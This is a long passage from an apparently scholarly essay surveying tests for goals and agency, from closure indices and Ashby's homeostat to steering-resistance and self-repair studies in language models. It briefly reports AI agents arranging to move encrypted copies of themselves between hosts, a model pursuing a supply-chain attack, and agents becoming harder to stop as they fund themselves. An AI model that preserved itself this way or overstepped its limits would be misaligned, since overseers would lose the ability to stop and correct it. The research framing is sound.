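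SCI = Σ [W(i) × internal(i) × functional(i)] / Σ W(i)

The sums run over all the interpreters the system needs. W(i) is how much interpreter i matters to the system's viability, which the investigator estimates by disturbing the interpreter. Internal(i) is 1 if the processes that maintain the interpreter belong to the system, and 0 otherwise. Functional(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the connection between sensing and acting, and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1. A bacterium should score near 1, because it builds its own receptors and the machinery that connects them to its swimming. A thermostat scores 0 because, although its sensor works, a factory made it and someone else has to repair it.

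López-Díaz and Gershenson use the index as one of six measures in their paper and do not consider it sufficient alone. For closure, they would prefer a list showing how strong the evidence is that each constraint matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nobody outside the system keeps supplying it.

### Three candidates

The same steps give different results for a weights file, a single answer and an agent that writes its own memory.

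| System | What it makes | What outsiders supply | What happens to damaged parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Nothing | The weights, the storage, the software that reads them | Someone restores a backup |
| Single answer | Activations, stored vectors, text | The prompt, the weights, the sampling software, chips and power | The network can recompute lost vectors, but cannot restore weights |
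| Agent with its own memory | Notes, descriptions of itself, some tools | The model, computers, accounts, most of the money, repairs | The agent can rewrite notes; people fix most of the rest |

The weights file has no processes to draw arrows between, unlike the chemicals in the test tube, which react with one another. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that models are bounded, as files on the machines that run them, but do not build that boundary as a cell builds its membrane.

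As a network generates an answer, it stores vectors for earlier tokens. These vectors steer later passes without changing, so they are constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, and they are produced by the same process they steer. If the server loses them, the network can recompute them from the text. This is a modest kind of regeneration, but it depends on the network's weights, which training fixed before the conversation began. The weights are also the main interpreters, since they determine what effect each token has. Generating the answer does not restore a weight if a developer changes it.

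The index for an answer should therefore be close to zero. It might be a little higher if the model writes itself a plan, such as to use metric units throughout, and later passes follow it. How much higher would depend on W, the importance of the plan to the answer's viability. But it is hard to say what survival would mean for an answer, since an answer normally ends when it is finished.

The best test case for an agent is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment designed around self-maintenance. *OpenLife* ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and let them choose what to do. Each agent kept a growing memory and a few text files describing who it was and how it should act. The software loaded these files every time the agent woke, and the agent could rewrite them, so each session helped shape the next. One agent, sami, used much of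 its daily budget by waking every few minutes only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its self-description around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would count as dead. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around the 85th day a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made many of the changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

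Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator gave the model a weight of 0.6 in the index, the surrounding software 0.3 and the agent's notes 0.1. Only the notes would count as internal, so the score would be 0.1. To get a real estimate, the investigator would have to disturb each part. The notes would probably still have a small share, because an agent can't do anything without its model. To check whether the notes deserve even that share, the investigator could delete the agent's self-description and see whether the agent rebuilt it from memory.

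The record of outside supplies should also include the agents' instructions. The original software included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed it and told the agents they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. If an OpenLife agent does try to survive, part of the reason may be that it was told it was artificial life.

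### How much help is too much?

Every organism depends on outside supplies, so dependence alone can't disqualify a system. Hintze points out that humans need essential amino acids and viruses need a host's entire metabolism, yet both can evolve. Hintze is asking whether language models could replicate, and this is a good defence of the claim that they could.

The comparison with amino acids works less well for closure. Amino acids are raw material, and the body makes the enzymes that work on them. The chips and software that run a language model are more like the enzymes, but the model does not make them. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise do not count viruses as autonomous apart from their hosts.

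One of Hintze's own experiments comes much closer to closure than OpenLife does. A small language model of about 1.2 million parameters emits a 1,791-byte program. The surrounding system runs this program, which trains a new model to emit the same program. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies in successive generations. The program builds the network that reproduces it, much as genes help build the machinery that reads them. The surrounding system still supplies the Python interpreter, the computer and the prompt that starts each round. No individual model repairs itself, so the lineage, rather than any single model, has some claim to be closed.

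The index doesn't measure how much a system pursues goals. This lineage could well score higher than an OpenLife agent because it regenerates its own weights, but Hintze trained the first model only to repeat the loop. An OpenLife agent can write a book, look for buyers and change its approach when nobody buys.

The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The OpenLife agents set up a scheme for vouching for one another, and a protocol under which the group would confirm that an agent's host machine had failed before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. If we count the whole group as the system, some of what each agent gets from outside itself comes from within the system. If we also include the researchers, the model companies and the power stations, nearly all of it does. But that system includes many people, who already maintain themselves, so we would learn little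 about the AI agents from finding that the system does too.

### Closure depends on the description

Even with the boundary fixed, whether an activity counts as closed can depend on how investigators divide it into processes. If they draw each forward pass and each new token in a single answer separately, they get a chain in which a pass produces a token, which enables another pass, and so on until the answer stops. A chain has no cycle, so the answer is not closed. But if they merge all the passes into "computing" and all the tokens into "writing", the answer is closed, because computing enables writing and writing enables computing.

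Brown and Vittadello developed their graphs partly to deal with this problem. They compare a fine description with a coarse one by mapping each small process to the larger process that contains it. A coarse graph can contain cycles that the fine one lacks, but their stricter type of mapping rules this out. The answer's cycle fails the stricter test because merging created it. A cell's metabolism and membrane maintenance happen at the same time and support each other throughout, so their cycle does not come from merging. The glider is a harder case. Its processes also happen one after another, and its graph closes because Beer treats a glider that returns to an earlier form as returning to the same point in the graph.

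Merging can also hide closure. A cell drawn as a single point shows no cycle unless the modeller adds an arrow from the point to itself as a reminder.

Claims of closure can still be tested, because each arrow means that one process would stop without another, and an experiment can prove that wrong. Brown and Vittadello also show that two theories of the cell can divide up its chemistry differently, with neither mapping onto the other, and still both match a finer graph of five processes with all the cycles preserved. Developers are well placed to draw fine graphs of neural networks, since they can record and alter every step. But Brown and Vittadello say that their framework does not separate living systems from non-living ones, and they do not offer it as a test for agency.

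### A statistical shortcut

Disturbing every part of a system is slow. Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, instead looks for signs of closure using only historical records, which cover 11,042 project-months across 50 open-source software projects. Gosme measures how well a project keeps its structure while its contents change. The measure is the share of altered files that still exist later, with a penalty for files that have moved, multiplied by the share of their original lines that survive.

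Gosme then tests whether past structure helps to predict developers' activity, and vice versa. This test, known as Granger causality, measures prediction and does not establish that one thing produces another. Gosme compares the two directions with a ratio, where 1 means that structure and activity predict each other equally well. In young projects activity was the better predictor, with a ratio that the paper gives as 0.71 in some places and 0.65 in others. In mature projects the ratio was 0.94. Gosme attributes the difference to established interfaces and automated tests, which increasingly limit what developers can change.

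The finding is shaky because it depends on the cutoff between young and mature projects. It holds with a cutoff of 20, 33 or 50 per cent, but weakens or reverses at 25 and 40 per cent. Gosme takes this as a sign that projects mature in bursts, but chance seems at least as good an explanation.

Gosme presents two-way prediction as necessary but not sufficient for closure. Bacteria suggest it may not be necessary. They are the standard example of closure, but a bacterium's DNA barely changes during its life, so a record of the DNA would hardly help to predict the bacterium's activity from one minute to the next.

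The signature would be easy to find in a language-model agent. The agent reads its notes before acting and adds to them afterwards, so its notes and activity should predict each other even if someone else pays for the computer it runs on. Software projects have a similar problem, because people write and repair the code. Gosme treats the code and its developers as one system, and does not claim that the results prove this system generates its own components.

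### Errors with networks

Closure would mostly produce false negatives as a detector of goals. The CoinRun player went right whatever was in its way, but it produced none of its own parts. When Claude Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, other people's machines and software kept it running throughout. A closure score near zero would have been correct, but it would not have shown what the model was trying to bring about. Companies that run their agents on rented servers can expect similar scores however capable the agents become.

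Systems that are closed but pursue no goal, such as the glider, would be false positives, as would loops that appear only in a coarse description. An untrained network is again a useful null model because it also receives its own output tokens as input.

Requiring adaptivity as well would exclude the glider, but survival would still be the only goal an investigator could report. Suppose an agent cuts its spending when its budget runs low. It might value its own survival, it might need to stay running to finish a task, or it might be following a suggestion in its prompt. It would protect its budget in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to make the agent choose between surviving and completing the task, and that experiment doesn't test for closure.

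The third step of the test, recording what an agent gets from outside, is still useful. For today's agents the list is long, and someone can withdraw most of the items on it. If an agent began to pay for its own computing, hold its own accounts and restore its own copies, it would need less from outside and be harder to stop, whatever its goal was.

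## Keeping variables within limits

The glider can survive only in certain surroundings but, unlike an animal, does nothing to stay in them. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a machine could do what animals do. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) starts from essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits if an animal is to survive. A man's systolic blood pressure is one, because he soon dies if it falls from 120 to 30, but the length of his hair is not, because going from 4 inches to 1 has little effect on him. Essential variables are also closely linked, so a rat whose pulse stops will soon stop breathing and cool to room temperature.

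You can find these variables without knowing any physiology, by displacing each one in turn and seeing whether the deviation fades or keeps growing until the animal is in a very different state, usually death.

Homeostasis keeps the variables essential to survival within limits. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, for example, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite rises. When there is too much glucose, the body releases insulin, and the kidneys pass the excess into the urine. Ashby includes learned behaviour, such as a cat keeping its skin temperature steady by moving closer as a fire burns low and backing away as it flares up. He defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within limits, though he wonders whether this makes the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes better adapted than Archimedes. A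 test for goals can drop the link to survival and use any variable a system might hold steady, such as the temperature of a room or the relevance of an answer.

### The homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built a machine called the homeostat, which could lose its stability and find it again. It worked like this:

1. Each of four units carries a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The magnet's position determines the current that its unit sends to the other three.
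2. These currents push the other magnets. The settings on each connection determine how hard they push and in which direction.
3. Under some settings the pushes cancel a disturbance, and the magnets return to the centre. Under others they amplify it, and the magnets swing further and further out.
4. If a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch on its unit steps to a new group of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers.
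5. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back. The unit then keeps those settings until something else drives the magnet out.

Each switch has 25 positions, so the four units have 390,625 combinations of settings. The machine drops any combination that lets a magnet swing too far and keeps the first that doesn't, without calculating which ones will work. Ashby calls a system of this kind ultrastable.

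In one run, Ashby twice reversed a connection so that the current drove a magnet away from the centre instead of back toward it. The first time, the next group of settings on the switch restored stability. The second time, three groups failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the homeostat. It became unstable, changed its settings and became stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable once more, so the new settings had depended on the fibre.

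An ordinary autopilot also corrects deviations, but it can't change how it corrects them. If an engineer connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would, in principle, also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby sees a similar pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism. When carmine grains reach it, it bends to one side. If the grains keep coming, it reverses the current of water that carries food to its mouth, and if that fails too, it contracts.

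In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as one that corrects familiar disturbances and can reorganise itself to deal with another type. One of his examples is a robot that moves toward light and adapts when left and right are swapped in its vision. An observer would say that the robot had recovered its goal of reaching the light, but the essential variables its mechanism regulated were the activity levels of its artificial neurons, not its distance from the light.

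### Disturb, then block

Ashby was relaxed about what counts as seeking a goal. A pendulum pushed to the right swings back to the left, and he accepts that one may describe this as goal-seeking. A detector can't be so generous, because nearly everything that lasts returns from some disturbance. But his experiments suggest a stricter test:

1. Choose a variable that the system might be holding steady.
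2. Disturb it, and compare what happens with what would have happened if nothing had opposed the disturbance.
3. Find out how the system brought the variable back, and block that route while leaving another open.
4. Disturb the variable again and see whether the system uses the other route.

A simple score for steps 2 and 4 is:

compensation = 1 − (actual deviation / deviation with no opposition)

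The score is 1 if the system fully cancels the disturbance and 0 if it does nothing. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the score works.

| System and variable | First disturbance | Score | Usual route blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl: distance from the centre | Someone moves it 4 cm, and it rolls back to 0 | 1 | A small curved wall stops it at 3 cm | 0.25 |
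| Thermostat set to 20°C: room temperature | An open window would cool the room to 10°C, but heating keeps it at 19°C | 0.9 | The heater is unplugged, and the room cools to 10°C | 0 |
| Bacterium: energy intake, normally 10 units | Food thins out, which would cut intake to 5, but it swims to a richer patch and gets 9 | 0.8 | Glucose runs out; after a pause it digests lactose and gets 8 | 0.8 |

The first disturbance doesn't distinguish between the three, and the ball has the best score. The ball settles passively, using energy from whoever moved it, and it can't go round the wall. The thermostat relies on fixed feedback. It uses fuel to correct an error, which makes its behaviour active in Rosenblueth and colleagues' sense, but a second heater in the room would stay off unless someone had wired it in. The bacterium compensates flexibly, at least in that it has a second way to feed itself.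 A hurricane fails when its usual route is blocked. It can regain strength over warm sea after crossing an island, but it weakens if it drifts over cold water, even with warm water 100 kilometres away.

The line between fixed and flexible is not sharp. Natural selection built the switch to lactose into the bacterium, and a thermostat with a backup heater would also count as flexible. Ashby admits that even the homeostat looks fixed if the description includes the positions of its switches, because it then follows a single unchanging set of rules. It seems to reorganise itself only to someone who watches the magnets alone. It is therefore more informative to count how many different obstacles a system can get around, and to give most weight to those it was not prepared for, such as the glass fibre.

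Unlike a test for self-production, this test can show which goal a system has. The CoinRun player, for example, protected its progress to the right but not its progress toward the coin.

### Moving patterns in Lenia

The test described so far requires an existing system to disturb. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) started without one. It used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell's value grows or shrinks depending on the values around it. Under most rules, the nonzero values die out or spread across the whole grid.

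Each search began with 40 random combinations of rules and starting pattern. The program picked a target a little further than any pattern had reached, and took the stored combination that had come closest to it. It then adjusted the rules and starting pattern so that the matter would form a compact disc at the target after 50 steps. It stored the result and picked another target, 120 times in all. Half the grid contained randomly placed obstacles, which destroyed any matter that touched them, so only patterns that survived collisions could reach the further targets. The patterns had no sensors, so an obstacle could affect one only by deforming it.

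To count as a moving agent, a pattern then had to stay in one piece for much longer than in training, without vanishing or exploding, and it had to travel. The researchers tested each pattern that met these criteria in 50 runs of 2,000 steps, with 23 obstacles in random places and one more directly in its path. They measured its robustness as the share of runs in which it still counted as an agent at the end.

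Ten directed searches produced 1,600 combinations, of which 486 gave moving agents, 261 of them with a robustness above 0.95. A random search with the same amount of simulation tried 117,000 combinations and found only 30 moving agents, 20 of them above 0.95. The directed search found far more moving agents, but those from the random search were at least as likely to be robust, even though they had never been trained on obstacles. With only 30 cases this could be chance, and many of the directed search's agents came from its early stages, before it had reached the obstacles. Still, patterns that can hold together and move for a long time may tend to have some robustness without being trained for it. Not all of them do, since the moving patterns that people had found by hand often died when they hit an obstacle.

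The ten best patterns also coped with disturbances they had not been trained on. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when cells updated at random times or the researchers shrank the whole pattern. Fast-moving obstacles were more often fatal. When the researchers deleted part of a pattern, it changed direction.

In the published version, Hamon and colleagues (2025) count a pattern as a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual and behaves functionally in its environment. The robustness score mainly measures whether a pattern maintains itself. A pattern that bounced off an obstacle and went the wrong way for the rest of the run would score as well as one that got around it. The targets existed only during the search, and the finished rules don't refer to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these patterns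 keep themselves intact, which the glider can rarely do, but not that they are trying to reach a particular place. To find out whether they have more than one way of repairing themselves, an experimenter could switch off one of the ten growth rules and repeat the test.

### Pushing a language model off topic

Researchers can disturb a language model's activations, although it has no body to damage. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did this to five models while the models answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. At every token, the researchers added to the activations a direction that represented an unrelated topic, such as cooking terms. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable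 topic. The researchers set the strength of each direction so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did the scoring. It counted a new attempt only if the answer explicitly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right". In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it toward body positions. Its first attempt, about standing, sitting and lying, scored 0. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

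Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of its steered answers. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, did so in less than 1 per cent. In 7,892 trials without steering, no model restarted. The effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder, because directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent.

Size may not explain the gap between models, since the five also differ in design and training. McKenzie and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B at an earlier layer, about 41 per cent of the way through the model, compared with around 60 per cent for three of the others. They chose the earlier layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, and they suspect that steering earlier leaves more layers in which to correct the effect.

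They also tried to block the recovery by setting 26 features to zero during steering. They identified these features as possibly involved by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. As a control, they removed random features that were active about as often and as strongly as these.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
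|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Told to get back on track if it went off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The 26 features contribute to the recovery, but most of it remains without them. Only about half were more active when the text was off topic, and removing either half reduced recovery on new questions, so "off-topic detectors" would not describe the whole set. The follow-up on new questions was small, and removing all 26 features lowered recovery from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of about three answers in 240.

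Two more controls help to show what causes the recovery. In the first, the researchers gave the unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered answer, as if it had written the opening itself. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about 50 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect that anyone has tampered with its activations.

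The second control tested why answers stay on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance on its own, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering, and 54.5 when it followed one of 447 successful restarts. Having recent on-topic text to build on therefore explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. Selection could also explain some of the rest, because the 447 answers were included only because they had recovered.

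The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without saying so. The researchers tried a second automated judge that looked for such cases, but dropped it because it gave high scores to answers in which a human saw little recovery. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. It then restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The words "wait, that's not right" are therefore weak evidence of a goal, and an improvement in the answer is stronger evidence.

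### Repairs inside the network

Networks also compensate without writing anything. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. The network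 might repair almost none of the loss of a head on one token, and so much on another that the prediction improved.

Some of this repair comes from normalisation. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, and before the final prediction a normalisation step divides that total by a measure of its size. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head would leave 14.5 if nothing else changed, but it also makes the total slightly smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number. If this raises the remaining score by 2 per cent, the result is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, which recovers more than half of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel when the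 head is removed.

More recent work suggests that such cancelling is routine. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just added. This tendency was absent early in training and then grew, so it is learned. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They think this helps explain why steering takes such a strong push. This pattern can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 repairs itself without showing it.

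A layer that counteracts its input in proportion to that input differs from a thermostat because, within one forward pass, it can't change the layer it is correcting, so there is no feedback loop. The quantity it helps to keep steady is a pattern of activations, which may have nothing to do with any outcome in the world. If ablating a head hardly changes the model's next word, that doesn't mean the model was trying to produce that word.

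### Which recoveries point to a goal?

An investigator can check the more mundane explanations one at a time. To find out how much of a recovery comes from normalisation, they can hold the divisor at its value from before the disturbance and run the network again. Whatever recovery disappears was due to normalisation. To check for redundancy, they can see whether the part that takes over changes its output when the first part is removed. If it doesn't, the network had a spare and didn't respond to the damage. To check for the influence of text, they can give the text to an undisturbed copy of the model, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

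A model whose recovery depends on the text may still have a goal. Ashby treats an organism and its environment as one system, and points out that many homeostatic mechanisms work through the environment. Sweating, for example, cools the body only if the air can take up the moisture. Similarly, a model that reads its own off-topic paragraph and returns to the question is correcting an error through something outside its activations. The prefilling result is evidence against the model monitoring its internal state, but it is compatible with the model aiming to answer the question. It is also compatible with imitation, since people who wander off the subject often write something like "anyway, back to the question".

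Researchers could test these explanations by changing the task and keeping the disturbance the same. For example, they could push the model toward the topic of body positions while it explains probability, and then while it explains yoga. If the model is trying to answer the question, it should correct the push in the first case and use it in the second. Normalisation would weaken the push about equally in both. Imitation is harder to exclude, but unfamiliar tasks would help, because the model would have fewer examples of how people return to the topic.

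Tests like this should use several strengths of disturbance. Llama-3.3-70B recovered most often when the steering was slightly weaker than the standard setting. Steering weaker than that left little to recover from, and stronger steering produced gibberish. Testing only at a high strength would have suggested that the model never recovers.

An investigator can directly disturb the outcome a language-model agent is supposed to maintain. Suppose an agent has the job of keeping a website running, and someone crashes the server. The agent restarts it, but a ten-line script could do that. If the restart command stops working, the script fails, while the agent might move the site to another machine or ask a person for help. Either response would be good evidence that its behaviour is organised around keeping the website running rather than around using the command.

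If the agent gives up instead, the result is ambiguous. The agent may never have had a goal beyond issuing the command, or it may have taken the block as a sign that it wasn't supposed to restart the server. The test is therefore more likely to detect goals in agents that push past restrictions, and can miss a goal that an agent pursues only by permitted means. To reduce this problem, the investigator can make the block look like an ordinary fault and leave at least one other route that is clearly allowed.

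## Information a system needs in order to persist

Pushing a model off topic or crashing an agent's server disturbs what the system may be trying to keep steady. An investigator can instead corrupt the system's information about its surroundings without disturbing that directly. If two couriers' address lists are swapped, their parcels go astray, but swapping their weather forecasts makes little difference. The lost parcels show that the couriers' work depends much more on the addresses than on the forecasts.

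*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing, and gives a way to measure it. Most information doesn't meet this definition. For example, the moss on a rock may show which way is north, but the rock would last just as long if it didn't.

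The method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period to study, such as an hour or a year.
2. List the states in which the two might start, with a probability for each. Work out how much the system's state reveals about the environment's, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.
3. Choose a viability function, a number for how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy. Entropy is high when a system could be in any of a great many states, and there are far more ways of being dead than of being alive.
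4. Scramble the correlations between system and environment, leave everything else as it was, and run events forward again. The drop in viability is the value of information.
5. Scramble only some of the information, in every possible way, and find the case that preserves the least information without changing viability. What remains is the semantic information.

Dividing the semantic information by the total from step 2 gives the system's semantic efficiency, which runs from 0 to 1.

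Low entropy is necessary for survival, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that it isn't sufficient. Entropy also doesn't show whether a system has kept its identity. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so one could in principle turn into the other with little change in entropy.

### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields to scramble each rock's information about its surroundings. A year later, about as many rocks have crumbled to dust as would have without the swap, so the value of information is very low for a rock. Moving hurricanes to other patches of warm sea also makes little difference to whether they last the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food around a forest and remembers where is more likely to die within the year if someone moves the bird to a different forest.

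The test therefore distinguishes the hurricane from the bird, which Friston's free energy principle and the simpler test for closure could not do. But the hurricane's result depends on the choice of surroundings. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, scrambling replaces one stretch of warm sea with another. If the data instead covered a whole region, with hurricanes over the warm water and calm air over the land, scrambling would put some hurricanes on land, where they die out. Over a few days, the value of information could well be positive, although a hurricane senses nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that every result depends on the chosen starting conditions, timescale and division of the world into system and surroundings.

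Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the bird's information "stored" because the bird has it at the start. A bacterium swimming toward food has to keep collecting information as it goes, and they call this information "observed". To test for observed information, an investigator scrambles what the system picks up at each step and leaves the starting conditions unchanged.

### Five places to look for food

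As an example, Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in a world of five places in a row, one of which, chosen at random, has food. The agent starts at place 3 with a full stomach and a target, the place where it "believes" the food is. This target is always correct at the start. At each step the agent moves toward its target. It eats if the food is no more than one place away, and it dies if it goes five steps without eating.

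The five places are equally likely, so a correct target carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. The agent doesn't need all of it. Food at places 2, 3 and 4 is within reach from the start, so the agent eats it whatever the target. An investigator can scramble the target among those three places without doing any harm. The agent then has only three cases to tell apart: food at place 1 (probability 0.2), food somewhere in the middle (0.6) and food at place 5 (0.2). The information that remains is:

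0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.464 + 0.442 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits

If place 1 were added to the middle group, the agent would sometimes head for place 3 or 4 when the food was at place 1, and it would starve. The semantic information is therefore 1.37 bits, and the efficiency is 1.37 / 2.32, or about 0.6.

To measure the value of information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scrambled the target completely. After five steps, the agent's viability was about 22.1 bits lower than with a correct target. This loss can exceed the agent's 2.32 bits of information because it measures how much viability falls without that information. The model gives a dead agent 100 bits of extra entropy, so a loss of 22.1 bits means roughly a one-in-five chance of being dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose the figure of 100, and a different choice would have changed the value of information but not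 the 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that walks away from its target. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer with less information. The amount shows only that the information affects survival, and you need the value to see whether it helps. The value would also be negative for a target-seeking torpedo, since good information about the ship leads it to destroy itself sooner. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this kind of behaviour pathological, but the torpedo is designed to hit the ship.

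### How accurate does a sensor have to be?

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a more realistic forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field, burning fuel, while food keeps appearing and decaying around it. It can sense food up to 4 units away. When it senses food, it turns toward it and moves straight ahead until it comes within 1 unit of any food. Its viability is its expected lifetime.

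The researchers reduced the forager's information by adding random error to the direction it turned. If the error can be up to 90 degrees either way, the forager has only 1 bit of information, enough to identify which half of the circle the food is in. Halving the maximum error adds another bit. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 levels of error.

Lifetimes hardly changed until the largest error reached about 14.5 degrees, and fell steeply with larger errors. This is because a forager that sets off at an angle still gets its food if it passes within 1 unit of it. For food at the edge of its range, 4 units away, the largest safe angle is the one whose sine is 1/4, or 14.5 degrees. Knowing a direction to within 14.5 degrees either way takes log₂(180/14.5) = 3.6 bits, and further accuracy adds almost nothing to lifetimes.

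Runs with a good sensor averaged about 750 time steps, fifteen times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. The formula for a useless sensor gives a lifetime of about 42 steps. The threshold was the same at six speeds and with four search strategies, including a random walk, because it depends only on how far the forager can sense and reach.

Even small errors reduce the forager's viability, because it takes a slightly longer route. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so it would count all information that improves accuracy as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues looked for the bend in the curve instead. *Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a tolerance for lost viability into the definition. Its simulated bacterium counts the food particles around it, from 0 to 9, and changes direction when the count falls. When the bacterium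 could count only to 3 or 4, depending on how plentiful food was, it still had at least 90 per cent of its normal survival rate.

A bend in a graph of viability against correlation is not enough to establish a threshold without scrambling the correlation. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) reports a similar plateau for a simulated planet and its plants, but does not claim a strict threshold because it lacks a full comparison with altered histories. All these results come from simulations, though *The Physics of Life* (2025) mentions a proposed flow-reactor experiment and synthetic cells as ways to test the theory in a laboratory.

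### Searching for agents

In all these examples, someone has decided beforehand what the system is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using the method to identify the system instead. An investigator would try many divisions of the world, timescales and starting conditions, and keep those with the most semantic information. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. This would be a stricter way to draw a boundary than looking for a Markov blanket, because the information must affect the system's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the search, and the choice of what to maximise, to future work.

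What a search for agents finds depends on which measure of semantic information it maximizes and whether it can choose the starting conditions. A hundred birds in separate forests have a hundred times the semantic information of one bird, so a search for the largest total would treat them as one system. A search for the highest efficiency might pick out a tiny part that has only one bit of information and needs it. If the search can also choose the starting conditions, it may find the mixture of land and sea that makes hurricanes appear to depend on information.

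The computation required rises very quickly with the size of the system. There are 1,048,574 ways to split twenty variables into a system and an environment, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to split a hundred. For each split, the investigator must also find the best partial scrambling. Five places allow 52 groupings, ten allow 115,975, and twenty allow about 52 trillion.

Sowinski and colleagues used about 8,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) for each set of parameters, even though they fixed the division in advance, used only one kind of scrambling, and ignored all food except the nearest item, because the full set of probabilities was impractical to compute. At that rate, testing every division of just twenty variables would take more than 8 billion core-hours. A large language model computes many thousands of activations for every token, so an exhaustive search is infeasible.

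An investigator could instead compare a few plausible systems, such as one conversation, an agent with its notes, or a group of subagents. This is feasible, but it can't find an agent that nobody thought to include.

Viability would also need a definition other than negative entropy. A model stuck repeating one word produces text with very low entropy, and weights that never change also have low entropy, so both would score high on viability.

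### Scrambling a language-model agent

No published study seems to have run the scrambling test on a language-model agent. As a proposal, it could work like this:

1. Run many copies of the agent on similar tasks, each in its own closed test environment, and choose an outcome to serve as viability.
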